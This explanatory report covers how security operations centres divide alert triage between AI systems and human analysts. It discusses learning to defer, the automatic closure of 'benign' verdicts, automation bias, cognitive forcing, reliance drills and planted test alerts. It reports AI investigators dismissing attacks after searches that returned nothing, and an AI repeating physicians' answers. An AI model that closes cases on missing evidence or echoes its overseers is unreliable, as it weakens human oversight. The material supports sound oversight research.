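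Hiding alarms had little effect on how well operators handled faults in a nuclear plant simulator. In the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, six two-person crews of professional operators handled simulated faults with different alarm systems. The strongest filter removed about 75% of the alarms. The crews preferred it, but they detected and handled the faults well with every system, perhaps because they had plenty of other information. They also wanted the hidden alarms to remain available on a separate display so they could confirm what was happening. The same arrangement would suit grouped security alerts, because an analyst may need the full list to check the AI's verdict.

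A grouped display can also give people a false sense of control. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes a study of 45 working operators from a South African fuel company, who faced simulated floods averaging 110 alarms in ten minutes. Those who focused on one area of the plant at a time understood more of what was going wrong. But many operators went back to a single long list, even though the researchers had trained them to use the area summaries. Some believed this improved their performance, because they noticed fewer alarms and didn't know what they were missing. An analyst who sees 12 groups instead of 400 alerts could easily make the same misjudgement.

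## Deciding which cases go to a person

When analysts work down a ranked list, they never examine the alerts left at the bottom when time runs out. A routing rule instead determines in advance which alerts the AI closes and which go to a person. Analysts can't correct the AI's mistakes on alerts that it closes without showing to them, so the rule limits how much human judgement can help.

### Routing by confidence, importance and action

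The simplest rule uses the AI's confidence in its own verdict. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a version in which the AI passes a case to a person whenever its confidence is at or below a fixed threshold. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used a similar rule on wildlife-camera photographs, most of which contained no animal. The AI sent a photograph to a person if its score fell between two limits. The researchers chose limits that made the combined system as accurate as possible while sending people about 1% of the photographs. The photographs sent to people were harder for the AI, which was right about only 57.7% of them, compared with 97.8% of those it kept.

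For security alerts, this rule should be stricter about closing alerts than about escalating them. If the AI closed every alert it was at least 90% sure was benign, it would close some with a 10% chance of being an attack, which is above the 9% escalation threshold for a SOC where a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The SOC could instead let the AI close only alerts with less than a 1% chance of being an attack. Ndichu and colleagues describe the usual aim as closing as many alerts as possible while wrongly closing no more than a set share of attacks, typically less than 2% in production systems.

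Rules that send a case to a person when the AI's confidence is low miss the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, warn that this often happens in situations missing from the training data, such as a new kind of attack.

Under routing by importance, a person reviews every alert about certain systems, however confident the AI is. Suppose a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false escalation on an office laptop, but 1,000 times as much on the server that stores everyone's passwords. The probability of an attack at which an alert should be escalated is then about 9% for the laptop and 0.1% for the server. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.1% of the alerts the AI closes on that server are attacks, the SOC would have to check about 3,000 of them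 and find no attacks. It may never collect that many, so having a person review every alert is simpler.

This rule requires an accurate list of the company's machines and their roles. Ndichu and colleagues doubt that organisations without one will benefit much from advanced ways of prioritising alerts. The rule can also keep early signs of an attack from reaching a person, because an intruder may enter through an unimportant laptop and only later reach the server.

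Routing by type of action means deciding whether a case goes to a person based on the action the AI would take. The AI can search logs alone because this changes nothing, but disconnecting a server could stop a company's work and may need a person's approval. *A Unified Framework for Human–AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes dividing tasks between AI and people by complexity and risk, but illustrates this only in a simulated network. A SOC should treat automatic closure of an alert as a consequential action. Analysts can reopen closed alerts, but in practice they don't reopen ones they have never seen.

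Requiring approval for every action can wear people out. Claude Code, an AI agent for programming, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people stop paying close attention to these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes. Most requests are probably harmless, so the 97% is weak evidence of carelessness. A test with 1,053 paid participants provides stronger evidence. Researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, Anthropic was promoting this check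 as a replacement for manual approval, and the participants had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects.

### Learning to defer

Confidence, importance and type of action all leave out whether the person would do any better than the AI. Learning to defer is a family of methods that compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set the goal of minimising the combined system's average loss:

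average loss = average over all cases of [(1 − r) × AI's loss + r × person's loss]

Here r is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the AI decides. If every error counts equally, the best rule is to send a case to the person when

chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the AI is right

Suppose a SOC has 100 alerts about scripts that hide their contents and 100 about traffic to an unfamiliar company. The AI is wrong about 20% of the scripts and 10% of the traffic alerts. Analysts are wrong about 30% of the scripts, which are hard to read, but only 3% of the traffic alerts, because they know which companies their employer does business with.

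| Routing rule | Errors on scripts | Errors on traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Analysts decide everything | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| Analysts get the alerts the AI is less sure of | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Analysts get the alerts they judge better | 20 | 3 | 23 |

Routing by confidence gives the worst result here because it sends people the scripts, which are even harder for them than for the AI. Some alerts may be too hard for both. Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) designed a decision framework that also covers cases where the experts reach their limits, and they give incident detection in SOCs as an example.

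Mozannar and Sontag train the AI and the routing rule together. Their method adds "send to the expert" to the AI's possible answers and uses examples of the expert's past decisions as training data. Training can then focus on the cases the AI will keep. If the AI is trained without regard to the expert, some of that training may be wasted on cases the expert already handles well.

The loss can also include the costs of different errors and of the person's time. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for example, adds a fixed price for each consultation to the cost of the expert's errors. Suppose the AI would close an alert that has a 5% chance of being an attack, and a miss costs ten times as much as a false escalation. Closing it has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. An analyst who misses 20% of such attacks and wrongly escalates 10%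 of harmless alerts has an expected cost of

0.05 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.195

Sending the alert to the analyst therefore saves 0.305. If a false escalation wastes 15 minutes of work, the saving is about four and a half minutes, so the analyst should see this alert only if reviewing it takes less time than that.

The person's error rate on the cases that the AI would hand over is the hardest number to obtain. In the wildlife project, individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of photographs in general. When Bondi and colleagues showed people photographs that the AI had handed over, they were right on only 58% without help. The participants were different people, and the researchers had deliberately chosen photographs that the AI got wrong half the time, but the drop is large enough that overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on these cases. A SOC's records have another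 weakness, because analysts who saw the AI's verdict may have repeated its mistakes.

### When analysts' time is limited

A SOC has too few analyst hours to send people every alert that they would judge better than the AI. It gets the most from those hours by choosing the reviews that prevent the most harm per minute. Suppose reviewing a large data transfer takes 30 minutes and prevents harm worth 60 minutes of work on average, while reviewing an unusual login takes five minutes and prevents harm worth 20. In half an hour, an analyst could review one transfer and save 60 minutes, or review six logins and save 120.

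Which cases should go to a person also changes during the day. When the queue is long, each new case delays the others, so *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) uses a penalty for consulting an expert that depends on the queue and covers both the waiting and the review itself. In a SOC, such a rule would send people fewer doubtful alerts during busy periods. It could also give attackers a reason to trigger a flood of minor alerts, so the SOC might exempt its most important systems from the rule.

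Analysts also differ in skill and workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) distributes alerts about possible fraud among several experts, each with a limit on the number of cases. The experts see only alerts that another model has flagged, so better distribution can't recover any fraud which that model missed.

### L2DHF, a deferral system for SOC alerts

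Jalalvand and colleagues built a deferral system for SOCs that keeps learning from analysts' decisions. They call it L2DHF, short for "learning to defer with human feedback". It handles each alert in four steps:

1. A prediction model gives the alert a priority, such as critical, high or low.
2. The system looks for a matching alert that an analyst has already judged. If it finds one, it uses the analyst's priority.
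3. For a new alert, a second model decides whether to accept the predicted priority or ask an analyst.
4. The analyst confirms or changes the priority, and the second model uses the answer to improve its later choices.

Jalalvand and colleagues tested the system on two public sets of network traffic. Its accuracy on critical alerts was 13–16% higher than that of their baseline systems on one set, UNSW-NB15, and 60–67% higher on the other, CICIDS2017. It also sent analysts 37% fewer alerts on UNSW-NB15.

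Ndichu and colleagues put the study by Jalalvand and colleagues in the lowest of their three evidence tiers. Its feedback came from a simulation instead of working analysts. They also object that the baselines were undisclosed and that the measure, "AP accuracy", is nonstandard, which makes the results hard to compare with other systems' results. The objection to the measure may be partly a misunderstanding, since they read "AP" as "average precision", while Jalalvand and colleagues use it for "alert prioritisation".

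Real feedback could also reinforce the AI's mistakes when analysts rely on it too much. Analysts in L2DHF check a priority that the AI has already suggested. If they accept a wrong one, their approval trains the second model to treat the AI's answer as correct, and the system applies the wrong priority to every matching alert. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) presents a system that can automate analysts' triage decisions, and any system that learns from those decisions could repeat their errors. A SOC could reduce this risk by hiding the AI's answer from analysts whose decisions it uses for training.

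### Closing "benign" verdicts automatically

Microsoft's phishing agent uses a much simpler routing rule. It closes the emails it labels "not malicious" and sends the rest to analysts. In the earlier example, 120 of the 1,000 reported emails are attacks. The AI flags 120 emails, 96 of which are attacks, and clears the other 880, including the remaining 24 attacks. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw a correct "malicious" verdict still dismissed 12% of the attacks. At that rate, analysts who review only the flagged emails would catch about 84 of the 120 attacks.

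The SOC could ask them to review the other 880 emails as well, with or without the AI's verdict:

| | AI closes the 880 | Analysts review them, verdict shown | Analysts review them, verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, out of 120 | 84 | 97 | 104 |
| Recall | 70% | 81% | 87% |
| Extra reading time | None | 26 hours | 35 hours |
| Extra false escalations | None | 120 | 300 |

The reading times assume 1.8 minutes per email with the verdict and 2.4 minutes without it, as in the trial. At 15 minutes for each false escalation, the full review would take about 56 hours with the verdict shown and 110 hours with it hidden. That is four to six hours for each additional attack caught.

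Both recall figures for the full review are probably too high. Attacks make up 2.7% of the 880 emails, compared with 5% of the emails labelled "not malicious" in the trial and 20% of the whole queue that the control group saw. People tend to miss more attacks when attacks are rarer. Reviewers would also have to stay alert for hundreds of emails instead of 25.

Bono argues for automatic closure because the review takes a lot of time and analysts usually agree with the AI anyway. With an AI that had 80% precision and recall, average recall was 79% for analysts without AI and 70% under automatic closure. Adjusting for experience narrowed the gap to four points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gains do not reduce protection. The trial is too small to support that conclusion, because it could easily miss a gap of several points with just over 50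 people in each group.

The argument that analysts add little also assumes that they see the verdict. Analysts who didn't see it missed far fewer of these attacks, though the order of the emails may be part of the reason. The result therefore supports hiding the verdict as much as it supports skipping the review.

### Checking a blind sample

A SOC can close most "benign" cases automatically and still estimate how many attacks it misses. It can send analysts a random sample of the closed cases without the AI's verdict, ideally mixed with other work so that they can't tell which cases the AI has cleared.

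Suppose employees report 10,000 emails, the AI closes 8,800 of them, and analysts check a random 5% of those. The analysts spend about 18 hours reading those 440 emails. The sample contains about 12 attacks, and the analysts catch ten at the trial's error rate. They also flag about 150 harmless emails, so someone has to confirm which flagged emails are real attacks.

Each email in the sample stands for 20 closed ones, and the analysts catch 83% of the attacks, so the ten attacks they found suggest about 240 among the closed emails (10 × 20 ÷ 0.83). Because ten is a small count, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 115 to 440, which would put the AI's recall between 68% and 89%. That range is wide, but without the sample, the SOC would learn about missed attacks only when they caused visible harm.

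Random samples work much less well for ordinary security alerts, where a SOC might have to check many thousands of closures to find one missed attack. The SOC could sample more heavily from closures based on weak evidence. If it records each alert's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven sampling when it estimates how many attacks it missed in total.

### Why AI investigators dismissed attacks

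Searches that return no records are one sign of weak evidence. In their October 2026 study of 1,247 alerts, Tsegai and colleagues found that AI investigators often treated a search with no results as a reason to close the alert. One common design, which chooses each search after seeing the last result, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five designs studied, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that had found no records.

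This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless. Investigations that found nothing also led to 937 correct closures, so closing the alert in these cases was right 82% of the time. The designs also made about as many queries before closing an alert as before escalating one, but four of the five found fewer records before closing.

AIDA, the researchers' own system, closes an alert only if it finds positive signs of harmless activity or has searched thoroughly enough to justify the closure. It treats an empty result as an open question and can order another round of investigation if important evidence is missing. It averaged 4.8 queries before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

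AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, while the best of the five common designs missed 91. AIDA sent analysts 18.4% of the alerts, compared with between 8.5% and 14.0% for the other designs, but even a perfect system would have sent them 18.0% of these alerts.

It is less clear how much the stricter standard for closures contributed. AIDA's final judge overturned 31 proposed decisions, all of them wrong escalations, so this step saved analysts work but did not catch any missed attacks. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. This suggests that most of the improvement came from how that agent gathered and interpreted evidence, including its instruction not to treat an empty search as proof of harmless activity. The researchers removed whole agents in these tests but left that instruction in place,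 so they did not measure its effect separately.

Searches returned nothing in only ten of AIDA's attack investigations, but those ten included four of its seven misses. In a second scenario, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts because a search had returned only the alert it started from, and all three of its reasoning agents accepted this incomplete evidence. AIDA's recall also depended on the LLM, ranging from 9% to 100% on the 300 alerts with five other models.

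A SOC could have a person check every closure that followed an empty search. However, AIDA's investigations averaged more than one empty result each, so this would probably send analysts many harmless alerts. A narrower rule could select only closures with no positive evidence that the activity was harmless.

### A model in which more review lowers detection

Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, reach a surprising conclusion about how many alerts people should review. In their mathematical model, three layers of AI-assisted detection flag 98.4% of attacks. Analysts review some of the flagged alerts and recognise 90% of the real attacks among them. The detection rate is

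detection = 0.984 × [share reviewed × 0.9 + (1 − share reviewed)]

Detection falls from 97.1% when analysts review 12% of flagged alerts to 88.5% when they review all of them, while false alarms fall from 12.6% of harmless cases to 0.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full human review is not the best way to detect attacks, and that a SOC should aim for a level of review between none and all.

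Detection falls because the model counts every flagged alert that nobody reviews as a successful detection, as if an automatic response always stopped the attack. Under this assumption, human review can only lower detection, because analysts sometimes dismiss real attacks. In the phishing example, too, the SOC would stop 96 attacks if it acted on all 120 flagged emails without review. Analysts who check the emails first catch 84, but they also spare some harmless emails.

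If nobody acts on an alert until an analyst has reviewed it, the result reverses and more review raises detection. Detection would then be 0.984 × share reviewed × 0.9, which rises from about 11% to 89% as the share reviewed grows from 12% to 100%. More generally, review lowers detection only if the automatic response works more often than analysts recognise a real attack. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that a less reliable response would favour more human review.

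In the model, detection and false alarms both change in a straight line as analysts review more cases, so with fixed costs, the best choice is to review either everything or nothing. At the model's attack rate of 2%, full review is better unless a missed attack costs more than about 68 times as much as a false alarm, not counting analysts' time. A real SOC could still do best by reviewing only some cases, because analysts would review the most doubtful alerts first and might become less accurate as they grew tired. The model leaves out both effects.

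Analysts in the model see only flagged alerts, so it also leaves out the main benefit of rechecking "benign" verdicts, which is finding attacks that the AI missed.

### What people do when the AI defers

Calculations about which cases to send to a person usually assume that people judge a case the same way whether or not they know the AI passed it to them. Two experiments show that knowing this can change their judgment, but the results differ on whether telling people helps.

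Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs that the AI had passed to a human. For each one, the screen showed that the AI had deferred, what it had predicted, both, or neither.

Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when they were told only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over the photographs with and without a deferral message. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

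Showing people the AI's prediction did harm partly because they and the AI found the same photographs difficult. Most people already agreed with the AI when it was right, so its answer could help only a few of them, but they were often unsure when it was wrong, which made them easier to mislead. A SOC that routes doubtful alerts to people should therefore consider hiding the AI's tentative verdict, at least until they have reached their own verdict.

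A study of medical decisions found a risk in telling people that the AI is deferring to them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians on real cases of patients with severe breathing problems. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each condition needed its own treatment. Clinicians judged three cases alone and six with an AI that scored each condition. For half of the clinicians, the researchers replaced the AI's wrong scores (and a few correct ones) with the message "the model defers to you". The table gives the results for conditions where the AI's score was likely to mislead.

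| | No AI | AI's score shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong scores prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as clinicians who saw the wrong scores. They may have taken a missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They had to confirm that the message didn't mean this before they could continue, but confirming it once may not have been enough. They may also have focused on the conditions that the AI did score.

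The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the later misses, but it would not explain why hiding the scores reduced one kind of error and not the other. Clinicians who had never used such tools in practice seemed to be affected most. Their rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with AI than without it, compared with two points for those who had used them. The researchers did not test this difference for significance.

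In the photograph experiment, people had only one question to answer about each photograph, so when the AI deferred, it left them the whole decision. The clinicians saw scores for some conditions next to a blank for others, which is closer to what a SOC analyst sees in an AI-written investigation. The investigation might find no malware on a laptop but leave open whether someone has stolen the user's password, and an analyst who reads the first finding could overlook the question about the password.

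The interface could list each open question and require the analyst to answer it before closing the alert. It could also name the missing evidence, such as login records that the AI couldn't access, so that the analyst doesn't mistake a lack of evidence for a sign that nothing is wrong. Neither experiment tested these designs or involved security analysts.

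## Keeping analysts attentive over time

Routing determines which alerts an analyst sees, but the analyst still has to examine the thousandth harmless alert as carefully as the first. A SOC can try to sustain that care by having analysts commit to an answer before they see the AI's, planting test alerts in the queue, or taking the AI away for part of the week. All of these methods take time, and most of the evidence on them comes from outside security operations.

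### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual response and makes the person think about the case. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

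Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs held the suggestion back:

- Participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Participants waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

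| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who never saw the AI still did much better on the meals it got wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide before they see the AI's answer to making them wait 30 seconds for it.

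Overall accuracy barely changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that, for meals the AI got right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time when they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. Some overreliance seems to have turned into underreliance.

That trade-off could still suit a SOC, where one mistake can do more harm than the other. In the earlier phishing example, the AI cleared 856 harmless emails and 24 attacks. If forcing changed analysts' answers as much as it changed people's meal choices, analysts would catch four or five more of the attacks and wrongly escalate about 43 more harmless emails. Forcing would be worthwhile if a missed attack did more than about nine times as much harm as a false escalation, not counting the extra time spent on each email. The rates come from a very different task, so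 only the method of calculation applies here.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among the half of participants who scored higher, forcing cut agreement with wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. In the other half, agreement fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who like to think hard. The evidence is thin, because both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

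Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and preference were only slightly lower, but when the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A SOC that chose its interface based on analysts' preferences could therefore pick the wrong one. Riva, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate this friction more readily than consumers.

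### Later tests of forcing

Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After a first look, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

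Ghosh and colleagues report that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the group that answered them did significantly better than only the "what if" group. No forcing design significantly beat the control group, and in one of the researchers' statistical models, people who answered the assumptions questions gave less accurate feedback than people who answered none. Dropout may also have biased the comparison. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 finished in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group, so less patient participants may have dropped out of the assumptions group.

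*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a gentler form of forcing, in which people saw only part of the AI's explanation and had to work out the rest. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

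Whether the physicians or the AI answered first made little overall difference in a 2026 trial with 70 physicians. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first, 82% when they answered first, and 75% with conventional resources alone. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, though physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so following it usually helped. A test of overreliance would need more cases in which following the AI doesn't help.

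The trial exposed a problem that could easily occur in a SOC. When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers and tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An analyst whose guess is passed to the AI may mistake repetition for independent confirmation. The interface should record the analyst's first answer but withhold it from the AI until the AI has finished.

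People are also less likely to change their answer once they have committed to one. When their first answer differed from the AI's, 27 participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least sure of their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most sure. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of product reviews, which influenced people most when they came first and often had no effect on people who had already read the reviews. Confident analysts may therefore be less likely to abandon a correct answer, but also less likely to correct a wrong one.

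Another approach directs attention to doubtful cases instead of slowing down every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

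The trial tested both cues together, so either could be responsible. The traffic light also fails if the other models make the same error, as they all might with a new kind of attack. Even so, a SOC could combine it with forcing by requiring a first decision only for alerts where a second model disagrees with the "benign" verdict, alerts on critical systems, and a small random share of the rest. Buçinca and colleagues also recommend saving the strictest designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

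### Planted threats at the airport

Airport security has the longest experience with planted tests. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes the feedback screeners receive. A screener who spots the fake threat gets a message confirming it, and one who doesn't respond within a set time gets a message that they missed it. Screeners who report a threat in a bag without a fake one get a message that no fake was present, so they know to treat the object as possibly real.

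Many countries require TIP, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. TIP is used mainly for training and measurement, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. TIP also makes threats less rare, which could counteract the prevalence effect.

The evidence that planted test cases can measure missed detections is stronger than the evidence that they can reduce them. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Evans, Birdwell and their colleagues added 100 test cases to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic in Boston, one or two a week for nine months. Half of the test cases were cancers, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. A group of radiologists who read all 100 cases in one session, where half of what they saw was cancer, missed only 12%. One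 or two test cases a week revealed the problem but were far too few to fix it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

Concentrated practice has worked better in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that raised detection was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people got feedback on every answer. Slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs did not raise detection, so interfaces that rely on a delay may not help analysts catch more threats.

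The bursts also increased false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) explains that people use the burst to estimate how common targets are, then keep using that estimate in the next stretch of work, where no feedback corrects it. This lowers their response criterion, so they report targets on weaker evidence, but it does not necessarily improve their sensitivity.

Warm-ups before each shift could create many false escalations for every extra attack they help catch. Analysts who saw the AI's "not malicious" verdicts in Microsoft's phishing trial had a sensitivity of about 1.2 and a criterion of about 0.5. If a warm-up moved the criterion to 0, analysts would catch 73% of attacks instead of 54%, but would wrongly escalate 27% of harmless alerts instead of 14%. If 1% of alerts were attacks, this would add about 74 false escalations for each extra attack caught.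 If one alert in 10,000 were an attack, it would add about 7,500. Warm-ups therefore make more sense for analysts who review a short list of serious alerts than for those who work through the raw queue.

### How many test alerts a SOC needs

A seeded test alert is the SOC's version of a projected gun: a realistic alert with a known answer, placed in the queue. To estimate how often analysts miss such alerts, the SOC needs enough of them to limit the effect of chance. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is

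number of test alerts = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

where p is the expected miss rate and m is the acceptable margin of error. With an expected miss rate of 30% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives

3.84 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 81

Halving the margin to five points would take about 323 alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the miss rate from 30% to 20%, a SOC would need about 290 alerts before the change and 290 after it.

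These numbers apply to the team as a whole. If nine analysts share 81 test alerts, each gets nine, and the margin of error for one analyst is about 30 points. An analyst with a true miss rate of 30% would miss five or more of the nine about one time in ten by chance, so managers should not rank or discipline people on such results. The formula also assumes that the alerts are independent. Eighty-one copies of the same stolen-password attack would mostly measure how well the team recognises that attack.

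Measuring overreliance also requires a comparison without the AI's verdict. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) proposes drills that plant mistakes in the AI's advice, either by editing its output or by instructing an LLM to give a convincing wrong answer. A SOC could attach a false "benign" verdict to 81 test attacks and show another 81 with no verdict. The difference between the two miss rates would estimate how much the false verdict raises the miss rate, to within about 14 percentage points. Hunter and colleagues have not tested whether the drills change anyone's behaviour.

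### Realism, wasted work and recognisable tests

Test alerts lose their value if analysts can recognise them as tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a representative sample of projected threat images. The screeners judged that 24% contained visible artefacts, 26% showed unrealistic scenarios, and 34% had at least one of these flaws. If a SOC's test alerts were flawed at the same rate, and analysts spotted every flawed one but missed 30% of the others, the SOC would measure a miss rate of about 20% and overestimate how careful its analysts are.

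A security alert is harder to fake than an X-ray image because analysts look beyond the alert. A fake alert about a suspicious login, planted as a test, needs a matching record in the login system, a real account, a machine in the asset database and plausible activity before and after. If those records are missing, a careful analyst will find nothing and may reasonably close the alert, while a careless one may escalate it and pass the test. The safest approach is probably to run a harmless version of the attack on a real machine reserved for the purpose, so that the logs are genuine.

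The added work is moderate. Investigating 81 test alerts would take analysts 13.5 hours at ten minutes each, the median time in the exercise by Kersten and colleagues, and somebody has to build the tests. A less obvious problem is that tests can outnumber real attacks. If a month's 10,000 alerts include one real attack and 81 planted ones, about 99% of the attacks that analysts find will be tests. Analysts may begin to assume that any convincing attack is a test and respond without urgency. Airport screeners avoid this because TIP identifies the test as soon as they respond. A SOC could likewise reveal each test after the analyst's decision but before anyone disconnects a server or wakes a manager.

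Hunter and colleagues also warn that unannounced drills, which show how people really behave, could mislead someone during an emergency. A manager may therefore need to choose the timing or let staff suspend the drills. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They add that employees who constantly expect to be tricked may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend debriefing staff after every drill, responding to a failure first with a simple warning, and assigning a course only if the problem persists.

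### Regular work without the AI

People also pay more attention to an automated task after doing it themselves. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation watched the engine. They were poor at noticing when the automation missed an engine fault. Halfway through the second of three 30-minute sessions, some participants took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed. Afterwards they caught significantly more of its failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated. The manual period helped both when everyone in a group took over and when only those who had been monitoring poorly did, so a SOC may be able to reserve manual periods for analysts who are monitoring poorly.

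A similar arrangement in a SOC would hide the AI's verdicts for perhaps two hours a week. In that time, at the reading speeds in Microsoft's phishing trial, an analyst would read about 50 of the emails that the AI had cleared, instead of 67 with the verdicts visible. The SOC would gain decisions that the AI had not influenced, which it could use to estimate missed attacks or train a routing system. But an engine gauge takes seconds to read, unlike an AI-written investigation, and no comparable experiment has tested whether a short manual period makes analysts check the next day's investigations more closely.

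Manual work helps preserve analysts' skills as well as their attention. Analysts who don't investigate alerts themselves may lose the ability to do so, or never acquire it. Swimlane, which sells automation for security operations, polled 500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom whose organisations use AI, in the same survey that found higher job satisfaction among security staff. According to Kitson (2026), in *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*, 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills, while 24% said it was limiting them. About one in five named overreliance on the AI's recommendations as their biggest worry.

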